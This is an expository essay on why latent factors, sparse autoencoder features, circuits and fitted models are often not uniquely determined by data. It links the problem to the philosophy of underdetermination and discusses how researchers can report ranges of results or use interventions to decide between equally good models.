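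The freedom grows with the number of factors. A linear model with ten measured variables and ten normal factors has 100 weights, but the data provide only 55 variances and covariances to determine them. The remaining 45 degrees of freedom are the angles through which the factors can rotate. Variational autoencoders are neural networks that learn a decoder together with an encoder, which estimates the factors from the data. They usually assume normal factors, and Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that they usually have the same problem.

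Pierre Comon proved that if the decoder is linear and at most one of the independent factors is normally distributed, the factors are determined up to their order, sign and scale (*Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) restates the theorem). Suppose two independent factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their values fill a square. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees stands the square on one corner. When the rotated factor w1 is close to its maximum, w2 must be close to zero, so the rotated factors are not independent and the analyst can reject them.

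### When the decoder can be any function

Independence of the latent factors isn't enough to identify them when the decoder can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that without restrictions on the decoder there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ in more than order and scale.

The proof builds on a construction from the 1950s that we can illustrate with height and weight. The first factor is height, and the second is each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two factors together reproduce both measurements exactly. But we could also start with weight and use the height percentile among people of the same weight, or start with body mass index. An analyst who required only independence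 could therefore call any measured variable an independent factor, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes as absurd.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can identify a disentangled representation from data alone without assumptions about both the models and the data. A representation is disentangled if each learned factor follows only one of the true factors. The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to transform such factors into new ones that have the same distribution, even though changing one original factor changes every new one. With a suitable decoder, the new factors produce the same data, so the data can't be used to tell the disentangled version from the entangled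 one.

Real images could still have a structure that common training methods exploit. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors. They used six kinds of variational autoencoder, each with six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds per strength, and scored every model with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the kind of autoencoder explained 37% of the variation in scores. Together with the strength of regularisation it explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. Models with poor settings and a lucky seed often scored higher than models with good settings and an unlucky seed.

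These percentages depend on the settings the group tried, and a wider range of strengths could have given the settings a larger share. They also don't follow from the theorem, because changing the seed can produce a model that fits the data less well, not only an equivalent one. More seriously for a scientist, the group found no reliable way to recognise the good models without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and similar measures showed no consistent relationship with disentanglement. The group also tried using labels on one data set to choose settings for another. The chosen model did at least as well as a randomly selected one in 59% of trials, or 55% if the measure of disentanglement changed too. The extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), emphasises that disentanglement measures don't always agree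 on what counts as disentangled.

### What makes factors identifiable

To get unique factors, the analyst has to add information or restrict the model. Either step requires an assumption about factors that nobody can observe directly.

| What the analyst adds | Assumption | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| An observed auxiliary variable, such as a patient group | Factors are independent within each group, and their distributions change enough between groups | Order, and a separate transformation of each factor |
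| Measurements over time | Factors are independent of each other at every delay, not normal, and dependent on their own past | Order, and a separate increasing or decreasing transformation of each factor |
| Interventions | Factors change separately often enough | Usually order and scale |
| Sparsity | Each factor affects only a few measured variables | Order, sign and scale in the linear example below |

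Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved the main result for auxiliary variables. To see why groups help, suppose division and stress both have variance 1 in healthy patients, but division has variance 4 in sick patients. In the sick group, rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives them a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 and a correlation of −0.6. The rotated factors are independent in the healthy group but not in the sick group, so the analyst can rule them out.

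Some differences between groups don't help separate the factors. If the factors are normal and only their means differ between healthy and sick patients, the rotated factors are still independent in both groups. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that no analysis can then separate the original factors. In general, their proof requires the groups to differ in enough ways. For five factors whose means and variances both change, the auxiliary variable must take at least 11 values.

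Even when the theorem applies, the analyst can recover each factor only up to a nonlinear change of scale. In the simplest models, where only the variance changes, the analyst can recover only the square of a factor, so a cell with stress well above average would look the same as one equally far below average.

Time series add constraints in a similar way. Division today must be independent of stress today, yesterday and the day before, and an incorrect pair of factors is unlikely to pass all these tests. This works only if each factor's past carries information about its present.

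Interventions can help because they change some factors and leave others alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for language models that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. It can recover the concepts up to their order and scale. But if a text's sentiment always changes together with its topic, the method can't separate the two.

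An analyst who assumes sparsity can prefer the factors that need fewer connections to genes. Suppose division affects only genes 1 to 10 and stress affects only genes 11 to 20. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each new factor affects all 20 genes, so the analyst can choose the original pair. Researchers have proved related results for nonlinear decoders. Sparsity is plausible if each process has its own genes, but many processes in a cell affect the same ones.

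### From a proof to a data set

A proof that factors are not identifiable holds at any sample size. A particular training run may still recover the right factors, but the model's fit to the data is no evidence that it did.

A proof of identifiability guarantees much less in practice than in theory. Khemakhem and colleagues' result for variational autoencoders requires unlimited data, an encoder flexible enough to represent the right answer, and training that reaches the true optimum. In simulations that met the assumptions about the data's structure, their method recovered five factors from 40 segments of 1,000 observations each, with an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors. Three other kinds of variational autoencoder did much worse. The method can therefore work with finite data when a researcher has built the right structure into them.

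The theorem still holds if the variance of division in sick patients is 1.1 instead of 4, but the rotated factors then have a correlation of only −0.05 in that group. A biologist who already knew which rotation to test would need about 1,800 cells from sick patients for that correlation to be twice its standard error, compared with 11 in the original example.

The assumptions may also be false. If fast division causes stress, the two factors aren't independent within each group, so the theorem doesn't apply. The biologist can't check this directly without measuring division and stress, which would make discovering them unnecessary.

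### Physical concepts from simulated data

The best-known claims of discovered factors come from physics. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduced SciNet, a network that compresses observations into a few numbers and uses them to answer a question, such as where a particle will be at a later time. The paper tests SciNet on four simulated problems and reports that it found the same quantities that physics textbooks use. For a damped pendulum, it stored the frequency and the damping in separate units. For quantum systems, prediction errors fell until SciNet had two numbers to describe one qubit (the basic unit of quantum information) and six for two qubits, as current theory requires.

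In one example, Iten and colleagues gave SciNet the positions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict later positions. They required its two stored numbers to change by a constant amount each week. SciNet then stored combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, which they compared with Copernicus's conclusion that the planets orbit the Sun.

SciNet's learned variables had to change by a constant amount each week. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards when seen from Earth, so its angle from Earth doesn't change steadily. In the simulation's circular orbits, Earth's angle as seen from the Sun changes by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars's by about 3.7. But the sum of these two angles also changes steadily, by 10.6 degrees a week, and so does their difference, by 3.2. Any two different combinations would meet the requirement, so another training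 run could return another pair. The result supports a description centred on the Sun, but not the claim that the network discovered the two planets' angles as separate concepts.

The separate units for the pendulum also depend on the physically relevant quantities being uncorrelated in the training data, which Iten and colleagues assume. They leave correlated quantities to future work. Locatello's theorem implies that even complete independence would not guarantee the separation. Iten and colleagues report that SciNet worked on every example they tried, but this doesn't imply that retraining would give the same factors.

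In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, Li, Gu and Wu (2024) extended SciNet to learn variables and the equations that govern them at the same time. They used simulated data from several historical problems, including Newton's law of gravity and Schrödinger's wave mechanics, and concluded that correct theories can emerge in the network. Physicists already know which variables to look for in these problems, but with an unknown system they would have no textbook quantities to compare with the learned factors.

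*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding a physical system's state variables, the quantities that completely describe it at one moment without redundancy. Using videos of real systems, from elastic double pendulums to flames, the method estimates how many state variables each system has and then proposes what they might be. The paper describes these proposals as "candidate sets" of variables, which is more cautious than its title.

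A swinging pendulum's angle and angular velocity describe its state, but so do its energy and its position in the cycle. Each pair determines the other, so both predict the rest of a video of the pendulum equally well. Two training runs could therefore each produce two state variables, but different ones. The number of variables is a more reliable discovery than their identity, both here and in SciNet's quantum example, because smooth reversible changes of variables don't affect it.

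### A biological test with brain scans

Khemakhem and colleagues also tried their method on recordings of activity in and around the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. They estimated the independent disturbances behind each region's activity and used these to infer which regions affect which others. They compared the resulting network with one from an earlier method that also uses identifiability theory.

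The two networks overlapped considerably but differed, and both contained connections that known anatomy rules out. The newer method's two incorrect connections could be indirect effects through another region, but the earlier method's errors could not be explained this way. The two methods should have agreed if the data were unlimited and their assumptions held exactly, so at least one of these conditions failed. Anatomy provided an independent check, but it can't show which of the anatomically possible connections were active.

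Sequencing machines count molecules, so biologists who look for factors of gene activity work with whole numbers. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their identifiability theorem covered discrete data, but they later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments suggest that identifiability may still be possible for such data, but the published theorem doesn't guarantee it.

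### Sparse features inside language models

Researchers also look for latent factors inside trained networks. A sparse autoencoder describes a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, but "sparse features" is clearer here because they are not input variables. Many hope a dictionary will list the concepts the model actually uses.

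In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They matched the features of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others.

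A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so a sparse feature that had rotated by 45 degrees would still count as shared. This is less lenient than it sounds, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. Still, a stricter definition could only have reduced the overlap.

The sparse features that appeared in only one run weren't all noise. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite accurately when it would be active. A researcher with only the other run would have missed it. On average, though, sparse features that appeared in more runs were easier to describe.

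The amount of disagreement depends on the design. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an older design that penalises the total activity of the sparse features than with a newer one that keeps only the most active. This may explain why earlier studies reported much higher agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, describes its training runs as robust across two seeds.

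Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined what the unstable sparse features contribute in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the language model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of the text's surface form. In simulated data with known features, different runs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but described it with different directions, much as the pairs z1, z2 and w1, w2 describe the same plane.

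This makes the instability less damaging than it seems from the 30% figure. A researcher could report the subspace, which other runs reproduce, without naming the individual directions within it. Removing any one unstable direction has little effect, but the whole subspace may still be important, because other directions may compensate for the one removed.

### Many circuits in one network

Explanations can differ even for a single trained network. A circuit is a part of a network that a researcher identifies as carrying out a particular task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

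The researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates consistent with their activity, or 45,543 interpretations in all. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" are different procedures with the same result. The researchers also started with two candidate procedures and searched for neurons that responded to interventions just as the steps of each procedure should. Both procedures passed this test perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different assignments of steps to neurons.

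As a network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because two circuits count separately even if one merely includes an extra neuron. TreeFARMS overcounts in a similar way when it lists the same splits in a different order. The networks are also far simpler than language models, for which nobody can list all the circuits. But the XOR result shows that a circuit can pass the usual tests perfectly without being the only explanation, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

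An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour may need only a circuit that works, but a scientist who claims to have found how the model computes its answer also needs evidence against the alternatives. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction. If disabling a circuit changes the model's behaviour on a set of prompts, this shows that the circuit affects behaviour on those prompts, but not that the computation happens only in that circuit.

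Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers also justify leaving out the rest of the network. Suppose two separate circuits each compute XOR and the network combines their outputs. Either circuit alone gives the right answers, so a researcher who stopped after finding one would miss half of the mechanism. If the researcher disabled that circuit and the network still gave the right answers, this would show that another part of the network can also compute XOR.

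## What one fitted model can support as a scientific claim

The 85 circuits that each computed XOR are a case of underdetermination, because the evidence didn't decide between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example. If someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, we know they didn't buy six oranges, but we can't tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

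### What Duhem and Quine argued

The early twentieth-century physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists have to combine a hypothesis with assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics before they can predict anything from it. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which one. For example, the theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment showed the opposite. Duhem argued that physicists could still have kept the claim that light consists of particles and changed another assumption about how those particles behave. W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge.

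Astronomers have had to make this choice. When Uranus didn't follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also deviated, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity replaced it.

Duhem also described a separate problem, now called contrastive underdetermination, in which several theories fit the same evidence even though no prediction has failed. Better evidence can break some of these ties, but others are permanent. For example, Newton's physics gives the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation could distinguish the two versions.

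Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of a rival explanation should reduce confidence in a theory. Philip Kitcher wants to see an actual rival before he gives up confidence. Kyle Stanford replies that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later replaced theirs, even though the evidence they had at the time also supported it.

### How far fitted models resemble rival theories

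Kitcher's condition is easy to meet for fitted models, because a program like TreeFARMS can produce millions of actual rivals. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out more generally that infinitely many models fit any data set within a given error, and that for any further prediction one likes, some of them make it. This is true even of a very flexible network, because an analyst can add the desired prediction to the training data, and some setting of the weights will reproduce it along with everything else.

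The models in a Rashomon set are an imperfect match for Quine's rival theories, which can differ in any assumption, including how the instruments work. The models all come from one data set and one model class, so they share the data's measurement errors and the class's restrictions. If a hospital recorded some deaths wrongly, all the good models fit the wrong records. Even a complete list of good models therefore covers only a small part of what a philosopher would count as the alternatives.

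Most ties between models are only approximate. In the example with two features correlated at 0.99, more test cases would show that x1 predicts slightly better than x2. An experiment could distinguish even Parikh's chain from the fork. Few ties between fitted models are therefore permanent in the philosophers' sense. The tie between rotated latent factors comes closest, because every rotation fits the observations exactly as well as the others.

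Many fitted models aren't theories. In Newton's law of gravity, each symbol stands for something in the world, such as a mass or a distance. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) argues that this isn't generally true of machine learning models, because a single weight in a network has no counterpart in the thing being modelled. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares such models to highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling their subject. Two networks with different weights are therefore rival accounts only when a researcher uses one to support a claim, such as "gene A matters for survival", that the other would contradict.

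### Patterns that good models share

In *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, Hancox-Li (2020) argues that whether models need to agree depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer checking that a model works as designed needs only an explanation of that model, but a researcher who wants to learn about the world needs a pattern that appears in many good models, because a pattern in just one could come from an arbitrary choice during fitting.

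The argument rests on science's long tradition of trusting results that several methods reach independently. If a result depends on one method, an error in any step can spoil it. If three independent methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.8%. In Hancox-Li's example, good models of the COMPAS data disagree, and those that depend more on race depend less on criminal history. A researcher with only one of these models could conclude that race is unimportant when the data don't support that conclusion.

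However, good models are rarely independent, and Hancox-Li leaves open how far they can count as independent. If there is a 20% chance that a fault in the data created the pattern, a thousand models fitted to the same data can all show it, and the chance of error is still at least 20%. Agreement removes doubt arising from the researcher's choice of model, but not doubt about anything the models have in common.

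Requiring good models to agree can also exclude true claims. In the two-feature example, x1 alone produces y, but a model that ignores x1 is nearly as good. A researcher who accepted only patterns found in every good model would therefore not report x1. Disagreement between good models gives a researcher reason to withhold a claim, but not to conclude that it is false.

### Choosing a model on purpose

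Rudin and colleagues see multiplicity mainly as an advantage. Real data are messy and limited, and experts often know things that aren't in the data. A doctor may notice that a model's predicted risk falls where, on physiological grounds, it should rise. Normally an analyst would have to add a constraint, fit a new model and show it to the doctor, who might then find another flaw. With the whole Rashomon set, the doctor can search for a model without these flaws. One interactive program, TimberTrek, lets users browse the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data. A regulator could also use such a set to check for a fairer model with the same accuracy.

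This use of outside knowledge can be scientifically sound. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that two theories with identical predictions can be unequally supported by evidence, because one may follow from a more general theory that has passed other tests. Similarly, laboratory experiments may support one of two equally accurate models of disease over the other. D'Amour also considers engaging with the subject matter a promising way to deal with multiplicity.

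Hancox-Li objects that experts can seldom supply enough constraints to leave only one model. Someone then has to choose among those that remain, and a company may prefer the one whose explanation looks best to customers or regulators. Such choices can influence people. When Lakkaraju and Bastani gave participants different explanations of the same model for bail decisions, participants found the model much more acceptable when the explanation left out race and gender.

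A scientist can make a similar mistake without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose a biologist believes that high activity of gene A shortens survival and keeps only the good models in which it does. The remaining models all agree with that belief only because the others were removed, so their agreement isn't new evidence about gene A, although the biologist may still learn something from them about other genes. Readers can judge the effect of such a filter if the paper reports what share of the good models the filter removed, because removing 90% may have determined the result completely, whereas removing 2% did little to determine it.

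Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, finds no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. This is a problem for a scientist who treats the simplest accurate decision tree as the mechanism of a disease. Rudin and colleagues recommend simple models mainly because people can check and correct them, which Manski's point doesn't affect. Their advice is therefore better suited to building a decision tool than to supporting a scientific claim.

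### Quantities defined for the world

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish checking a model from learning about the world, two purposes that researchers often confuse. For learning about the world, they recommend that researchers start with a question about the features and the outcome, and work out whether they could answer it from the probability distribution of the data. Researchers then use a model to estimate the answer and calculate how uncertain the estimate is.

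One example concerns the maths grades of Portuguese students, on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear regression on the students' grades in Portuguese has a slope of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91. If the relationship is really linear, students whose Portuguese grades differ by one point differ by about 0.77 points in maths on average. A neural network that uses all the available features reduces the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights can be interpreted in this way. The researcher can still average the network's predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade. This average, called a conditional partial dependence, estimates those students' actual mean maths grade.

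Equally accurate models can give nearly the same answer to a question of this kind. The table applies such a question to the two-feature example, assuming the features are normally distributed.

| Model | Coefficient of x1 | Average prediction for cases with x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 2 | 1.01 |

The coefficients suggest three different roles for x1, but the models' averages are almost identical. When x1 is 1, x2 is 0.99 on average, so a model that uses x2 still gives nearly the right answer. If good models gave very different averages, that would suggest there are too few data to answer the question.

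The averages don't show which feature produces y. The average outcome for cases with x2 = 1 is 0.99, so x2 looks almost as informative as x1. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, such methods reveal only associations. Williamson and colleagues' population-level importance has the same limit. A confidence interval also accounts only for chance variation within the sampled population, so an interval for patients at one hospital may be wrong for patients elsewhere.

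### Evidence that connects a model to its subject

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that link uncertainty limits what we can learn from neural networks more than not understanding how they work does. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence that the model's causes or dependencies also operate in the real world.

She begins with a well-understood model. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of different races. A coin moved to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. Even with this low threshold, the board was segregated after enough moves.

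Schelling's model showed how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, but not that it had arisen this way in any real city. Researchers did not test the idea until the early 1990s, when they found some limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause. They didn't need to examine the model more closely to do this, and it makes no difference whether the model is run with coins or on a computer. By the same reasoning, two networks with different weights could be equally useful if the same evidence connects both to the world. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, summarises the view as holding that a machine learning model offers only a possible explanation until researchers have reduced the link uncertainty.

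Critics reply that a scientist who doesn't understand a network may be able to predict a phenomenon with it but not explain it. Multiplicity adds a practical difficulty. Suppose one network predicts survival from gene A and another predicts it equally well from gene B. A laboratory finding that gene A drives tumour growth supports an explanation based on the first network, but researchers need to know which gene each network uses to see this and to choose the right experiment. Schelling's model doesn't have this problem because its one mechanism is obvious.

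Sullivan later gave transparency a larger role. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that when mistakes would do more harm, researchers need both stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model. Oh (2024) similarly argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that explanations calculated after training, though only approximate, can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. An explanation from one network is therefore a reasonable starting point for a study but a poor basis for its conclusions.

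### Four meanings of "gene A matters for survival"

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what a researcher wants to claim. "Gene A matters for survival" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This model relies on gene A | Scrambling or attribution on the fitted model, with enough samples for a steady answer | Whether other good models rely on it |
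| Every good model in this class relies on gene A | A lowest reliance clearly above 1, from a complete search or a proved bound | Other classes, unmeasured genes and other patients |
| Gene A is associated with survival in the population | An estimate with its uncertainty, from representative patients and preferably confirmed in a new group | Whether changing gene A would change survival |
| Gene A affects survival | An intervention on the gene, or observational data with well-supported causal assumptions | How the effect works and in which patients |

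The claim that one model depends on gene A can be true even if gene A has nothing to do with cancer, because a model can learn a chance pattern. It is still the right claim for a hospital that wants to know what its software depends on.

A researcher can refute the claim that every accurate model uses gene A by finding one that doesn't. Fifty retrained networks that all use the gene don't prove the claim, because retraining can miss accurate models that ignore it.

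For the claim about the population, the researcher has to specify which association they mean. Gene A may be associated with survival on its own but add no information once the doctor knows how fast the tumour is growing. The random gene lists showed that associations of the first kind are common in breast cancer, so we learn little about a particular gene from finding one.

Only the last claim would justify developing a drug against gene A. Even a successful drug trial could leave some doubt about the mechanism, because a drug may affect other genes too.

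Establishing one claim in the table doesn't always establish the others, even those above it. Suppose gene A shortens survival but gene B is a near-copy of it. Some good models will then leave out gene A, even though it affects survival. Now suppose instead that genes A and B are each active in half of patients, independently of each other, and that patients do badly when exactly one of the two is active. Every good model has to use gene A, but half of the patients with gene A active do badly, and so do half of those with it inactive, so gene A has no association with survival on its own.

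### What researchers can report

If a paper gives only one model's importance scores, readers can't tell which claim the evidence supports. A more informative sentence would be: "Among logistic regressions with at most ten genes and a loss within 2% of the best, reliance on gene A ranges from 1.0 to 1.6." This names the model class and the tolerance, and the 1.0, which means no reliance, shows that at least one good model doesn't rely on the gene. Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the tolerance, whether they searched the whole class or only sampled it, which other classes they tried, and whether experts excluded any models. Repeating the calculation at several tolerances shows whether the conclusion depends on the tolerance chosen.

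Manski makes a more general argument for reporting a range. In his field, econometrics, a quantity is partially identified if the data and credible assumptions can only narrow it to a range, however large the sample. Suppose a study follows 100 patients with high activity of gene A. After five years, 60 are alive, 20 have died and 20 have lost contact. The survival rate is 60% if all the missing patients died and 80% if they all lived. A study of 10,000 patients wouldn't narrow this range if a fifth of them still lost contact.

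The researcher could report a single figure of 75% by assuming that the missing patients resemble the others. But sick patients may be more likely to stop attending, and the data can't show whether they are. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact results that depend on such unsupported assumptions. He calls it "dueling certitudes" when researchers make different assumptions, reach contradictory results, and each report theirs as exact. Two papers can easily contradict each other in this way if each ranks genes from a single fitted model.

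A range of results from equally accurate models can still guide a decision. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* cites a method by Tulabandhula and Rudin for choosing a decision rule that performs well across the outcomes predicted by any good model. For example, a doctor can choose a treatment without knowing which model is right if it does better than the alternative under every good model.

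The models in a Rashomon set are usually all fitted to data prepared in the same way, although choices about preparing the data can matter as much as the choice of model. In a multiverse analysis, researchers repeat the study with every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. Three ways of handling missing values, two definitions of survival and four model classes give 24 analyses. If gene A matters in 20 of them and the four exceptions all use the same definition of survival, readers know which choice to examine. That pattern is more useful than the proportion, which doesn't mean there is an 83% chance that gene A really matters, because all 24 analyses use the same patients and the researchers decided which choices to include.

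### Breaking a tie with new evidence

To resolve a tie between models rather than only report it, researchers need evidence about cases in which the models predict different things. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find such cases, using images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer to one of the other two. If the pointer is below 5, the network must use the left one, and otherwise the right one. The correct answer is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more, and 0 if not.

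In the training images, small digits were close to green and large ones close to red, so a network could solve the task using either shape or colour. Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, for example by changing its colour, the networks' answers were wrong for the digits' shapes 26% of the time, because the networks had learned to use colour.

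More images of the same kind couldn't have revealed this. Suppose two candidate models agree on everything that occurs in the data but disagree on 30% of possible interventions. Any method that uses only the data will choose between them in the same way whichever is true, so for at least one of them its expected error on the interventions is 15% or more. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires that the data never include cases where the candidates disagree. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the error on edited images fell to 3% as the training set grew. Ordinary observation can therefore distinguish between two explanations if their predictions sometimes differ in naturally occurring cases, such as a few patients with high activity of gene A but not of gene B.

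For cases that never come apart, Khanzadeh and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. List the candidate models that fit the observations.
2. Find the cheapest intervention on which two of them disagree.
3. Carry it out and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no allowed intervention would separate the remaining candidates.

Several candidates may remain at the end, but if the true one was on the original list, they all predict the result of every allowed intervention to within a chosen tolerance. The researchers tested this on 18 networks built so that one internal unit represented each digit. The candidates were descriptions of how these units responded to shape and colour. On average the procedure needed 13.6 edits per image, and choosing edits at random took about eight times as many to reach the same point. The guarantee was correct in all 1,728 runs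 where the true description was among the candidates.

The guarantee can fail without warning if every candidate shares an error. In three of the networks, the unit that was supposed to represent the pointer digit had no effect on the answer, because the network read the pointer through a separate route. Every candidate description assumed that it did, and the procedure never checked this assumption because it tests only points on which the candidates disagree. When the researchers allowed direct changes to the unit and a wide range of edits, 97% of the runs on these networks ended with a false guarantee. A researcher who trusts a pattern because all good models share it could be misled in the same way.

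Random interventions can expose a shared error. Twenty of them on these networks refuted 69% of the false guarantees. If the shared error affects 5% of possible interventions, about 60 random ones give a 95% chance of finding it. Interventions are far easier to run on a network than on a patient, because a researcher can edit an image with little effort and observe the network's output exactly.

In the laboratory, biologists would apply the same approach by choosing an experiment for which the models based on genes A and B predict different results. Suppressing gene A while gene B stays active should slow tumour growth if gene A drives it, and change nothing if gene B does. They would also have to suppress gene B in a separate experiment, because a third gene could control both and drive the growth itself.

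Duhem's problem also applies here. If the tumour keeps growing after the biologists suppress gene A, the gene may be irrelevant, but the suppression may also have been incomplete, or another gene may have compensated for the loss. The biologists can measure gene A's remaining activity to see whether the suppression was incomplete. They can test for compensation by suppressing gene A together with the genes most likely to replace it.
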